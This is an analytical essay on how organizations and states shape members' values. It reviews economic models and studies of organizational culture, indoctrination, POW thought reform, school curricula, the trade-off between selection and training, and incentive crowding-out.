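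A member may also refuse a pay cut. If he works hard to avoid feeling that he has let people down, as in Akerlof and Kranton's model, he need not be any happier than before and has no reason to accept less. Bosworth and Snower (2017), in *Narratives, Organizational Ethics and Social Dysfunction*, study a manager who wants workers to stop something harmful, such as taking bribes. She chooses the wage, the chance of catching offenders, and how often to remind workers of the official standard. Each worker adjusts his private standard to reduce the discomfort he feels when his actions differ from his beliefs and when his beliefs differ from the official standard. A manager who reminds workers more often chooses a lower wage. But workers move closer to the official standard when they earn more, because part of the wage compensates them for putting up with the reminders. If the wage doesn't compensate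 them enough, they stop complying and risk dismissal.

### How a culture passes on, and how it goes wrong

In all these models, someone at the top decides what members should value. *Organizational Dynamics* (Besley and Persson 2022) drops that assumption. In its basic model, managers pick up their values from other managers, and the leader can only decide how much to delegate.

Besley and Persson (2017), an earlier version of *Organizational Dynamics*, uses the example of a computer company with many divisions. Each division has a senior manager who prefers either mainframe or personal-computer projects, regardless of what customers want. In any period, the market favours one kind of project. A division whose manager is free to choose earns 1 if his project suits the market and 0 if it doesn't. The leader can impose the right project, but the division then earns less, say 0.6, because she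 lacks local knowledge. She knows what share of her managers prefer each kind of project, but not which managers prefer which. Delegating also makes the divisions harder to coordinate. Suppose this costs the company *d*²/4 per division when she delegates to a share *d* of them.

With these numbers, she delegates nothing unless more than 60% of managers agree with the market. She delegates 40% of the divisions if 80% of managers agree, and 80% of the divisions if all of them do. Agreement in values therefore produces both delegation and good results, so someone comparing companies could easily mistake delegation for the cause of the good results.

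Each junior manager learns from a senior one and later takes over a senior post. He leans towards the identity whose holders he expects to get the projects they like more often. Suppose the market favours mainframes 60% of the time and most managers are mainframe people. In mainframe periods the leader delegates a lot, so even the personal-computer managers often get the projects they like. In personal-computer periods she stops delegating and imposes personal-computer projects on every division. The personal-computer minority therefore gets its preferred projects often enough to keep attracting juniors. In this example the mainframe share settles at about 77%, and the company earns 0.62 per division on average. It would earn 0.70 if all its managers were mainframe people.

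The leader could push the culture that way if people believed her promise never to delegate again. Mainframe managers would then get their projects 60% of the time and the other managers would get theirs 40% of the time, and juniors would choose accordingly. But she would profit from delegating once the next mainframe period arrived, so nobody has reason to believe the promise. Besley and Persson conclude that even a leader who cares about the distant future can be stuck with a culture that doesn't suit the company.

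The outcome changes if managers also care how others of their own kind are doing, which Besley and Persson call a tribal identity. A group's size then makes it more attractive. If this loyalty is strong enough, a mixed culture cannot last, and the company ends up with only one kind of manager, which depends on the initial mix. For example, if the weight on fellow members in Besley and Persson's formula is 8, all managers end up on the mainframe side whenever that side starts with more than about 36% of them.

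If the market then changes to favour personal computers 60% of the time, the tipping point moves to about 64%. A company that is already 90% mainframe people still moves towards 100%, although it would now do best with none. A culture can therefore become misaligned with an organization's purpose without anybody having taught the wrong thing. The damage in this example is modest, with the company earning 0.66 per division instead of the 0.70 it would earn with the right culture. It still does better than a mixed company would, because the leader sees which product the market favours and overrules her managers when she has to. A company whose leader had risen through the mainframe side and misread the market would do much worse.

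Besley and Persson add "charismatic" leaders to the model, who can persuade managers to act against their own preferences. Such a leader can delegate freely while she is in charge. If managers have no tribal loyalties, the culture also drifts towards the one that suits the organization best, then drifts back when she leaves. If they have strong tribal loyalties, they make good decisions for as long as she stays, but the culture may still settle on one that suits the organization less well.

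Besley and Persson had IBM in mind. In 1980 it still had 62% of the mainframe market, but its share of the whole computer market had fallen from 60% in 1970 to 32%. They quote a study, based on interviews with IBM's management, that blamed a culture that promoted executives who were "too inbred". The story fits their model, but it would also fit others, because a company with most of a profitable market has good commercial reasons to protect it, whatever its managers identify with.

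### Whether training changes people

Cable and colleagues ran a field experiment on socialization at Wipro, an Indian company that answers customers' calls and messages for other firms. They varied about an hour of orientation among 605 newcomers. In one version, a senior manager told newcomers that the job would let them be themselves. The newcomers worked on a problem-solving exercise, thought about what they were like at their best, and introduced themselves to the group in those terms. Each got a sweatshirt with their own name on it. In another version, a manager and a star employee talked about Wipro's values, and newcomers discussed what made them proud of the company. Their sweatshirts had the company's name. A third group had the usual training, which dealt mainly with skills.

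Six months later, the first group had more satisfied customers and more of its members had stayed. A companion article, *Reinventing Employee Onboarding* (2013), reports that, compared with the group that had talked about themselves, turnover was about 27% higher in the company-pride group and about 47% higher under the usual training. So adding an hour about the company seems to have worked better than the usual training alone, and adding an hour about the newcomer seems to have worked best. A laboratory experiment at an American university, with people hired briefly for a research team, gave a similar ranking.

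This is evidence against the view that a collective gets the most out of people by replacing their identities with its own. But the experiment measured quitting and customers' ratings, which don't show what newcomers had come to value. Making people feel at home also has more room to reduce quitting in a call centre, where staff can easily leave for a competitor, than among cadets or conscripts, who can't. An independent replication would be useful too, because in 2025 Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure after an investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in four other papers, which she denies.

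A second experiment tested how an occupation's culture affects people who already belong to it. For *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. Half answered questions about their jobs, such as which bank employed them, and the other half answered questions about leisure, such as how much television they watched. Each then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, and could earn about $20 for each winning toss. Nobody could tell whether a given person was lying, but an honest group should report close to 50% winning tosses. The leisure group reported 51.6% and the job group 58.2%. Reminding people in other industries of their work had no such effect.

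The bankers probably already had more than one standard of conduct and applied the laxer one when thinking about work, since a few questions can't have given them new values. If so, what a collective teaches may guide its members' behavior mainly while they think of themselves as members. In terms of the linear contract, *θ* would be higher at the office than at home.

Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant effect of the reminder (*Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, 2019). Cohn and his co-authors replied that many banks had declined to take part, and that those that agreed may have had less to fear. This is a fair point, but it also applies to the bank in the original study. The two studies support a claim about that one bank but leave open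 whether it holds for the banking industry.

Neither experiment followed people from before they joined, so neither can separate what a collective teaches from whom it attracts. Jennifer Chatman tried to separate the two in *Matching People and Organizations* (1991), which studied 171 new auditors at eight of the largest US accounting firms. The auditors sorted 54 statements about values by how well each described the job they wanted, and experienced staff sorted the same statements by how well each described their firm. The correlation between the two rankings measured how well an auditor fitted the firm. Chatman measured the auditors' values shortly after they joined and again about a year later.

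Both selection and socialization played a part. Recruits who had spent more time with the firm before joining were closer to its values when they arrived. Among recruits who started out equally close, those who had spent time with a mentor and gone to the firm's social events were closer a year later. Auditors whose values fitted the firm's well were more satisfied and stayed longer. This design is much better than a single survey because it accounts for where each recruit began. But mentors and social events were not assigned at random, and recruits who were already warming to the firm would probably have gone to more of its events.

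Joshua Jackson and colleagues tested whether military service changes personality in *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012). They followed 1,261 young German men from the end of school, when Germany had conscription but allowed men to do civilian service instead. The men who chose the army were already less agreeable, less open to experience and less prone to worry at school, so the researchers compared recruits with men in civilian service who had seemed similar beforehand. After training, the recruits were less agreeable than these men, and they still were five years later, when most of them had gone on to university or ordinary jobs.

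Matching on school-age personality can't rule out other differences between men who chose the army and men who avoided it. If the effect is real, though, it lasted after the men had left the army, when its pay and discipline no longer applied to them. It is also not obviously a change that armies intend, since agreeableness covers trust, sympathy and willingness to cooperate, and armies spend a good part of basic training trying to make recruits rely on one another.

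## Indoctrination and ideology

Critics of armies sometimes call basic training indoctrination. People nearly always use the word as an accusation, but philosophers of education disagree about what makes teaching indoctrination. Ranalli (2022) explains in *Indoctrination* that some theories focus on content (what someone teaches), some on method (how they teach it) and some on outcome (what the teaching does to the learner). Other philosophers focus on the teacher's intention.

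### Four definitions and three cases

On a method theory, a teacher indoctrinates when he instils beliefs "with no regard for argument or evidence", as *The limits of indoctrination talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) puts it. The philosopher Antony Flew defended a content theory, in which indoctrination means implanting firm belief in doctrines that are false or that nobody knows to be true. I. A. Snook argued in *Indoctrination and Education* (1972) that a teacher indoctrinates only if he wants pupils to believe something whatever the evidence. In outcome theories, the test is whether the learner can still think critically about the subject afterwards.

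Three examples show the differences. A child chants the multiplication table until she knows that 7 × 8 is 56. A recruit spends ten weeks learning to obey orders immediately and to put his unit first. A convert living in a closed sect hears from everyone he meets that the founder speaks for God.

| Theory | Rote arithmetic | Basic training | Closed sect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Yes, because chanting gives no reasons | Yes, for whatever drill instils | Yes, if members repeat claims instead of arguing for them |
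| Content | No, because the sums are correct | No for marksmanship, perhaps for "the unit comes first" | Yes |
| Intention | No, if the teacher is happy for her to check | Only if instructors want loyalty to survive any evidence | Not if the leaders sincerely think the evidence supports them |
| Outcome | No, because she can count and check | Depends on the recruit | Depends on the convert |

All four theories give at least one odd answer. The method theory counts teaching the multiplication table as indoctrination. The content theory does not count a biology teacher as indoctrinating his pupils when he makes them too frightened ever to question evolution, because evolution is true. The intention theory does not count a sect leader as indoctrinating anyone if he grew up in the sect and believes he is passing on facts. *Another Look at Indoctrination* argues that intention is not necessary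 and that the debate neglects the learner's experience. Outcome theories consider the learner, but they imply that if two people go through the same sect and only one can later question it, the same treatment was indoctrination for one and not for the other.

One usable test for indoctrination, which combines method and outcome, is whether the process bypasses or disables members' capacity to assess and reject what it instils. The test does not depend on whether the teacher means well or is right, so it can apply to any collective.

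Chanting the multiplication table bypasses a child's judgement for a few weeks, but it isn't indoctrination, because she also learns to count and can then check the table herself. Military drill deliberately bypasses a recruit's judgement so that he takes cover before thinking. If he can still conclude off duty that the war is wrong, he has gained a habit without losing his capacity for judgement. That capacity has been partly disabled if his training has taught him to regard every doubt as a betrayal of his friends. A sect indoctrinates a convert if it keeps him away from its critics and treats his doubts as sins. Most workplace socialization falls well short of this, since employees go home in the evening to people who don't care about the firm's values.

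The answer is often a matter of degree, and it can differ between two beliefs held by the same person.

The test also separates indoctrination from persuasion, here meaning offering reasons that the hearer can weigh. (Barnard's "method of persuasion" was much broader.) An army recruiter who tells an applicant the pay, the length of service and the casualty rate is persuading him. If the recruiter hides the casualty rate and rushes him into signing while he is excited, he is manipulating the applicant by getting around his judgement or exploiting its weak points. Manipulation may affect one decision and leave the applicant's values unchanged. Indoctrination takes longer, aims at beliefs or values that will guide many later decisions, and makes them hard to revise. A threat differs from both because the person who gives in to it usually knows that he is giving in.

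### Controlling what members hear

A collective that controls which evidence reaches its members can mislead even those who reason well. Suppose a convert initially sees a one-in-five chance that the sect's founder is honest. Nine outsiders have dealt with the founder, and each would give a good report two times in three if he is honest and one time in three if he is dishonest. By Bayes's rule, each good report doubles the odds that he is honest and each bad one halves them.

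Three of the outsiders speak well of the founder and six speak badly. If the convert hears all nine, the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:32, a probability of about 3%. If the sect passes on only the three good reports, the odds rise to 2:1, or about 67%. The convert's only mistake is to assume that nobody selected the reports. If he knew that there were nine and that the sect passed on every good one, he would infer that the other six were bad and still arrive at about 3%.

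Censorship works best on people who don't know how much it removes. This is one reason for a sect to restrict its members' contact with outsiders as well as their reading, since a visiting brother might mention what has been censored.

### Prisoners of war

Chinese captors combined this kind of control with public commitment during the Korean War. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American prisoners on their release in 1953 and described their treatment in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956). The captors separated officers from their men, held back mail unless it contained bad news, and recruited informers, so that prisoners stopped confiding in one another. They gave lectures, made prisoners discuss them, and asked for small concessions before large ones. Robert Cialdini, who draws on Schein's work in *Influence*, describes how a prisoner might agree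 that the United States was not perfect, then write down some of its faults, then read the list to a discussion group.

Saying something in public may change what people believe, because they want their beliefs to match what they have said. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959), students were paid to tell the next participant that a dull task was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than did those paid $20, who had an obvious reason for lying. According to the theory behind the experiment, beliefs change in this way only if people feel free to refuse. David Vaidis and colleagues tested this in 39 laboratories in 2024 by having people write essays in favor of a view. The writers moved toward that view, but those who felt free to refuse moved no further than those who did not. If that result is right, such exercises might influence even people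 who cannot refuse, such as prisoners.

The program in Korea had little lasting effect. About 4,400 American prisoners went home and 21 refused to (less than half of one per cent), and most of the 21 later left China. Schein concluded that the program had produced a good deal of collaboration but little change in belief. The number who refused is a poor measure of how many converted. It may be too high, because some of the 21 feared prosecution at home for collaborating, or too low, because a returning soldier who had come to sympathize with communism had good reason not to tell an army psychologist.

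Robert Jay Lifton studied a more intense form of indoctrination for *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). He interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese intellectuals in Hong Kong after they had left China. Many of the Westerners had spent years in cells where their fellow prisoners pressed them day and night to confess. Some arrived confused or still defending their captors, but only a few kept those views for long. Lifton's Chinese subjects had chosen to leave, so they can't show how thought reform affected the many people who stayed.

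Schein later argued that a new belief lasts only if the people around the convert support it. Prisoners who went home lost that support within days.

### Why a group might make membership unpleasant

A convert in a free country, unlike a prisoner, can usually leave, so it is puzzling that some groups with very loyal members demand celibacy, strange clothes or a break with old friends. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone explained how such rules can help a group even if its members learn nothing from them.

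A congregation's benefits depend on its members' contributions. People who rarely turn up still enjoy the full choir and helpful neighbours, so the group faces the same free-rider problem as Holmstrom's teams. It can't measure devotion well enough to reward it, but it can observe visible acts, such as whether a member has shaved his head.

Suppose half the members are committed and give ten hours a week, while the other half are lukewarm and give two. Each hour in the group's average is worth 1 to a committed member and 0.2 to a lukewarm one, so at the current average of 6 they gain 6 and 1.2. (Each member's own effort stays the same throughout, so it can be left out.) The leaders then impose a useless dress code that reduces everybody's gain by 3 through embarrassment and lost friendships. The lukewarm members leave, because even a group averaging ten hours would be worth only 2 to them,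 less than the 3 they would lose. The average rises to 10, and a committed member now gains 10 − 3 = 7, up from 6.

The code has to lower each member's payoff by between 2 and 4. If it lowers it by less than 2, lukewarm people will want to join a group of committed members. If it lowers it by more than 4, the committed members would rather have no code and put up with the free riders.

Rules can also lead the members who stay to contribute more. Suppose a member has 12 free hours a week. After he has given *R* hours to the group, another hour there is worth 10 − *R* to him and 6 to the other members combined. An hour of amusement elsewhere is worth 4 to him. He ignores the others' gain, so he gives the group 6 hours. If the group bans dancing and the theatre, his best remaining amusement is worth 1 an hour, so he gives the group 9 hours. The ban by itself leaves him 13.5 worse off, but if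 everyone responds the same way, he gains 18 from the others' extra hours.

The dress code selects members and the ban alters their incentives, but neither changes anyone's values. Burdensome demands are therefore not indoctrination in themselves, though they can contribute to it. A convert who has given up his savings and friends has nobody to discuss his doubts with and would find it painful to admit a mistake.

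Iannaccone found that members of stricter American denominations attend more services, give more of their income and belong to fewer outside groups. This fits the model, but the same pattern would appear if devout people simply preferred strict churches.

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested a related idea by counting the sacrifices that 83 nineteenth-century American communes required, such as giving up alcohol, meat or private property. Religious communes required more than twice as many as secular ones, and the religious communes that required more lasted longer. Among secular communes, the number made no detectable difference. Iannaccone's model doesn't explain this contrast, since a useless dress code should drive free riders out of a socialist commune too. Sosis suggests that people accept a sacrifice more readily when they think it is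 sacred. The link between sacrifices and longevity is also hard to interpret because communes that lasted longer had more time to add rules and leave records of them.

### Why states took over schools

Governments have long hoped that schools would make people obedient. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan (2022) compared primary school enrolment in 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015, and found that it grew faster after civil wars but not after banking crises. In the 12 countries that had civil wars under non-democratic governments, about 20% of children were enrolled before the war. Twenty years later, enrolment was 11.2 percentage points higher than the trend in countries without a civil war would predict.

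In Chile, one such expansion followed a rebellion. Congress had failed to pass national schooling bills in 1843 and 1849. Then, in 1859, the mining province of Atacama led an uprising that the government struggled to defeat. President Manuel Montt blamed the people's ignorance and "evil passions", and a schooling law passed in 1860. The government then concentrated its new schools in Atacama. These schools were hardly a concession, since they taught Catholic doctrine and the rebels had wanted the Church out of state affairs.

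Paglayan's comparison can't rule out other changes that followed civil wars, and she leaves open whether the schools made anyone more obedient. *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, an Education Next review of a later book by Paglayan, argues that the United States does not fit the pattern. Almost all white men there could vote before mass schooling began, and the Civil War did not lead the state to expand schooling in a similar way.

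### A new textbook in China

The best evidence on whether a curriculum changes political views comes from China. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced new high school textbooks, one group of provinces at a time. One aim was to give students "a correct worldview". The new politics textbook covered Chinese institutions much more than the old one had, and the word "election" appeared 120 times, up from 2. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces who had started high school between 2006 and 2009.

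Students who started a year apart in the same province could have used entirely different books. The researchers estimated

*y* = cohort effect + province effect + *β* × (new curriculum) + noise,

where *y* is an attitude and *β* is the effect of the new curriculum. Suppose trust in officials rises by 0.15 from one year's entrants to the next in a province that switched books, and by 0.02 over the same years in provinces that did not. The estimate of *β* is then 0.13. Lasting differences between provinces cancel out, as do national changes from one year to the next.

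The new curriculum moved students' views by around 10–20% of a standard deviation in the direction the government wanted. Students trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, which suggests that the effect came from the book's content and not from a more trusting generation.

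The size of the effect can also be expressed as a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who hold a view because of the message, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. If 60% of students would have rejected a view under the old book and 55.2% reject it under the new one, the rate is 4.8/60, or 8%. The median rate across the survey questions was also 8%. For comparison, Cantoni and colleagues cite an estimate of 3–8% for the American television channel Fox News.

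The reform failed in other respects. Students' sense of national identity did not change significantly, and their support for environmental protection moved, if anything, in the wrong direction. They were less likely to have invested in stocks and bonds, but their political activity hardly changed, perhaps because students have few chances to take part in politics.

Only 18.6% of the students who received the online survey answered it. The researchers later gave a paper version to 347 students who had not answered online, and the effect was in the same direction as in the online survey for 8 of 12 groups of questions. Peking University students are also unusual in that they learn textbook material well, which could make the effect larger than elsewhere, and have a reputation for liberal views, which could make it smaller.

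Cantoni and colleagues conclude that an authoritarian state can indoctrinate students effectively. By the test above, this goes further than their evidence. The students had internet access and knew that the Communist Party chose their books. Some may have changed their minds because they learned about village elections from the new book. The survey shows that a textbook can shift opinions, and that the shift lasts between one and four years after school. It did not measure whether the students had become less able to question those opinions.

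### Nazi schooling after fifty years

The Nazi government rewrote the whole school curriculum around race and made young people join the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used the 1996 and 2006 waves of the German General Social Survey to see what remained of this indoctrination. It counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions about Jews.

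About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with about 4% of all respondents. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for education, sex and views of the economy. On a broader measure that averaged seven questions, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher than everyone else, which is about 30% of a standard deviation. Men born in the 1920s, however, were no more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the most fanatical had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died.

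Anti-Semitic parties had run in German elections between 1890 and 1912. In the third of districts where those parties had done best, nearly 8% of people were committed anti-Semites in the modern surveys, against about 2% in the third where they had done worst. The extra hostility of the 1930s generation was also larger in places with a history of voting for these parties. The numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town made no difference.

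Voigtländer and Voth infer from this that schools and youth groups did most of the indoctrinating. That is plausible, but they reach it by elimination. Every German child went through Nazi schooling, so there is no unexposed group of the same age to compare them with. People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, flight and defeat as children, which may have affected their views. In the survey, about nine in ten of the 1930s generation did not hold the extreme views that the regime had tried to teach them, or at least did not admit to them, which is surprising if indoctrination was total.

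### When schooling backfires

Attempts to shape children can also strengthen the identity they are meant to weaken. The United States went to war with Germany in 1917, and by 1923 twenty-three states had restricted foreign languages in elementary schools to make immigrants' children more American. *Backlash* (Fouka, 2020) studied how the bans affected the children of German immigrants.

The working paper, Fouka (2016), compares Indiana and Ohio, which banned German in schools, with neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky, which did not. It also compares people who were of school age under the ban with older people. Affected children with German parents were 6–9 percentage points more likely to marry another German-American and 7–9 points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children more distinctively German names, with a difference about as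 large as that between Ted and Adelbert.

The backlash was weaker or reversed among children with only one German parent. It was stronger in counties with few Germans and in those with many Lutherans, whose churches had run German-language schools. Fouka argues that where a child would meet few other Germans, parents who cared about German culture had to teach it themselves, and the ban gave them a reason to try harder. Slides by Fouka (2023) support this with figures on Sunday schools and on church services in German.

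Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer studied how English-only laws affected immigrant children in general. According to a summary by SIOE, a society for economists who study institutions, the laws had very little effect on average, though English literacy rose among children in city centres and those whose parents were illiterate or not fluent. Their findings are compatible with Fouka's, because a policy that pushes children of mixed couples one way and children of two German parents the other can have no effect on average. Fouka also cites research finding that language policies made populations more alike in nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia.

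### How far control goes

Nazi Germany controlled almost every part of childhood for up to twelve years and moved the average attitude by about 30% of a standard deviation, while a politics textbook in China moved attitudes by 10–20%. The comparison is rough, since the Nazi effect was measured half a century later and much of it may have faded. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that a collective with enough control can make its members believe anything. The prison camps in Korea showed that conduct was much easier to control than belief.

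The people around a member seem to matter more than the intensity of the teaching. Nazi lessons took hold best where neighbours already agreed with them, and lessons in English failed where parents resisted. But support from other people can't explain everything that lasted. Germans born in the 1930s still showed hostility in the surveys after spending most of their lives in states that officially rejected Nazism. Their families and friends may have gone on agreeing in private, or people may rarely reconsider what they learned as small children unless someone close to them gives them a reason to.

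## When a collective pays, selects or teaches

Changing what people value is slow and often fails, so a collective that can pay for good results has little reason to attempt it. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi tried to work out when paying is enough, starting from the parts division of a large company. Its purchasing department had a staff of 22 and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped those items employed about 1,400 people.

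Ouchi described two arrangements, a market and a bureaucracy. In the market, a purchasing officer asked three or four manufacturers for a price on a part, considered how reliable each had been, and chose one. He didn't need to know how they made the part, because competition between them had already produced a fair price. In the bureaucracy, warehouse foremen watched people pick and pack orders, checked each worker's output at the end of the day, and told them what to do next.

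He thought the market needed far less administration, but his figures are weak evidence for that. Three of the 22 purchasing staff were managers, a higher proportion than in the warehouse, and moving boxes takes more people than comparing quotations. He has a better argument for why the warehouse couldn't copy the purchasing department. To pay packers by the task, the warehouse manager would need a price for every task, including many that come up only once, and people to check that each task was complete, which would recreate the hierarchy the manager had wanted to avoid.

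Ouchi's third arrangement is the clan, a group whose members share its aims so fully that nobody has to price their work or supervise it closely. The warehouse relied on this a little when it chose its foremen from workers who already cared about the company's goals, because a foreman's job is harder to judge than a packer's.

### Results, conduct and values

The arrangements a collective can use depend on whether its managers can measure results and whether they know what behavior produces those results. Ouchi gave an example of each combination.

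| | Managers know what conduct works | Managers don't know |
|---|---|---|
| **They can measure results** | Check either one (the Apollo moon programme) | Check results (a fashion boutique) |
| **They can't measure results** | Check conduct (a tin-can plant) | Rely on values (a research laboratory) |

A sales team is like the boutique in that nobody can write down exactly what makes a customer buy, but the till records whether she does, so commission works well. When selling is routine, a manager can specify the job and watch people do it. Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, found that shops were more likely to pay a salary when they could specify the sales job in advance.

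A supervisor on an assembly line who sees every step done correctly knows the product is sound without inspecting it. Paying each worker for their share of the result would be much harder. Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, points out that the 10,000 workers in a steel mill could in principle trade with one another as separate businesses. They don't, because nobody could tell how much of a tonne of steel each of them had produced.

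Managers of a research laboratory can't specify the steps that lead to a discovery, and its value may take decades to become clear. So they hire people whose long training has taught them what good science is, and they encourage seminars and publication, which reward the right attitudes even when nobody can yet judge the work.

Much of the work of intelligence services belongs in the same cell as the laboratory, though Ouchi did not discuss them. Some of it is easier to check, since a second translator can go over a translation. But if an analyst warns of an attack and none comes, she may have been wrong, or the warning may have led the enemy to call it off. A service therefore depends heavily on screening, training and loyalty, but it can't rely on them alone, because one disloyal member can do enormous damage. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, whose father had also worked for the agency, began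 selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed two polygraph tests while he was spying, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

In his second paper Ouchi added how far members' own aims differ from the collective's.

| | What members must accept | What guides them | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Market** | Cheats deserve punishment | Prices | Performance is clear, even if aims differ widely |
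| **Bureaucracy** | The same, and superiors may give orders and check work | Rules | Performance is fairly unclear and aims differ somewhat |
| **Clan** | All of the above, and common values | Traditions | Performance is very unclear but aims are close |

Each method of control in the table requires more from members than the one above it, and less accounting. None of the three works if performance is unclear and aims also conflict. Ouchi tentatively suggested that control then becomes a ceremony. He thought school systems might be an example, since they survive because the public believes in their purpose, whether or not anyone can show that they achieve it.

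Ouchi thought bureaucracy was the most common arrangement because it can work even when members are strangers and turnover is high. He expected it to work less well as tasks became more interdependent and therefore harder to measure. But he also expected people to move more often and have less in common, which would make clans harder to sustain. He supported the scheme with examples and did not test how often organizations fit it.

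### Choosing people or changing them

A collective that needs committed members can select people who are already committed or teach commitment to the people it has. Suppose a test costs $1 per applicant and identifies suitable people perfectly. Finding a suitable person then costs $2 on average if half the applicants are suitable, and $20 if one in twenty is. Teaching that costs $10 per recruit is cheaper whenever fewer than one in ten applicants are suitable.

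Real tests are sometimes wrong, and their errors matter most when suitable applicants are rare. Suppose a test passes every suitable applicant but also one in five of the others. If half the applicants are suitable, about 83% of those who pass will be suitable. If one in twenty applicants is suitable, that share falls to about 21%. Applicants who know which answers the collective is looking for will make the test less accurate.

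Teaching a member is worthwhile only if the benefits exceed the cost before he leaves. In the linear contract, raising a member's concern for results from 0 to 0.5 was worth about 0.19 per period, so training that costs 1 is worthwhile only if he stays for more than five periods. When a member leaves, the collective also loses what it spent on finding him. High turnover therefore favours supervision that works with nearly anyone.

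Ouchi also saw a moral difference between selection and training. Selecting people who share the organization's values gives both sides what they want, whereas training those values into a middle-aged employee with few other job options may mean using economic pressure to change him.

Selection can help a collective even if everyone is equally committed to some mission. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models agents who care about their employer's mission, such as teachers who believe in a particular way of running a school. An agent's effort *e* is also the probability that his project succeeds, and it costs him *e*²/2. Success is worth *π* to the employer and *θ* to the agent, apart from his pay. The employer pays a bonus *b* for success and cannot fine him for failure.

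The agent chooses *e* = *b* + *θ*, so the principal keeps (*π* − *b*)(*b* + *θ*) on average, before any fixed wage. This is largest when *b* = (*π* − *θ*)/2. If the agent cares more about success than the principal does, the best bonus is zero. If the agent has a good offer elsewhere, the principal has to pay more. With *π* = 0.6, three teachers at a strict school might compare as follows.

| Teacher | *θ* | Bonus | Effort | School's gain |
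|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes in strict schools | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Prefers progressive schools | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Cares only about pay | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Suppose a strict school employs a teacher who prefers progressive schools, and a progressive school employs one who prefers strict schools. If the schools swap teachers, both pay smaller bonuses and get more effort, although neither teacher's preferences have changed. The model assumes that schools can see which mission a teacher prefers, so it leaves out the difficulty of finding out.

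Matching also makes an organization harder to change. If a new government turns the strict school into a progressive one and leaves the bonus at 0.15, the first teacher's effort falls from 0.45 to 0.25. Besley and Ghatak warn that public bureaucracies are exposed to such a drop in effort because politicians can impose a new mission on them.

Employers sometimes worry that good pay or prospects will attract the wrong people. Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues tested this in Zambia by varying how the government advertised a new community health worker post (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). Advertisements that stressed career prospects drew applicants who were on average less concerned with helping others. But the additional applicants who were good enough to be hired were more talented and just as public-spirited, and they did the job better. Because the government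 had enough applicants to choose from, it could hire more talented people without hiring less public-spirited ones.

### When one method spoils another

In the cases so far, adding a bonus has not changed members' own motivation. In *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a penalty seems to have weakened it. Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with children whose parents came late. They recorded late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parent was more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

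Over the next few weeks, late arrivals at the six centres almost doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed just as high.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them pay for her time instead. Suppose a parent would have paid 15 shekels to avoid the guilt. If a fine of 10 removes the guilt, the parent has less reason to be on time than before. In the notation *v*(*a*) + *r*(*a*), the centres changed *r* and accidentally also changed *v*. A fine of 30 shekels would still have deterred this parent, so the experiment doesn't show that large penalties backfire.

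Loss of guilt doesn't explain everything. If the fine had removed parents' guilt for good, lateness should have risen again once the fine was dropped, and it did not. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents hadn't known what the centre would do to people who were often late, and learned from the fine that the worst was a charge of 10 shekels.

The size of a payment mattered in another of their experiments, reported in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). Pairs of Israeli high-school students collected donations for charity. Unpaid pairs raised about 239 shekels on average, pairs promised a bonus of 1% of what they raised collected 154, and pairs promised 10% collected 219.

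Later reviews find that crowding out is common but not universal. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), by Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes, surveys fifty experiments, in which incentives often weakened people's concern for others and less often strengthened it. Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues (2014) pooled 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport. People who enjoyed a task performed better whether or not they also received an incentive. Their enjoyment predicted performance less well when pay depended directly on results, which suggests that such pay partly replaces enjoyment as a motive. Incentives better predicted how much people did, while enjoyment better predicted how well they did it. These findings are mostly correlations, so they can't show that incentives or enjoyment caused the performance.

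Who sets a penalty can matter as much as its size. In a laboratory experiment, Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) let people contribute to a common fund, with a small fine for those who didn't. The fine had little effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose considerably when the group voted for it. This was probably in part because the vote showed members that others intended to contribute.

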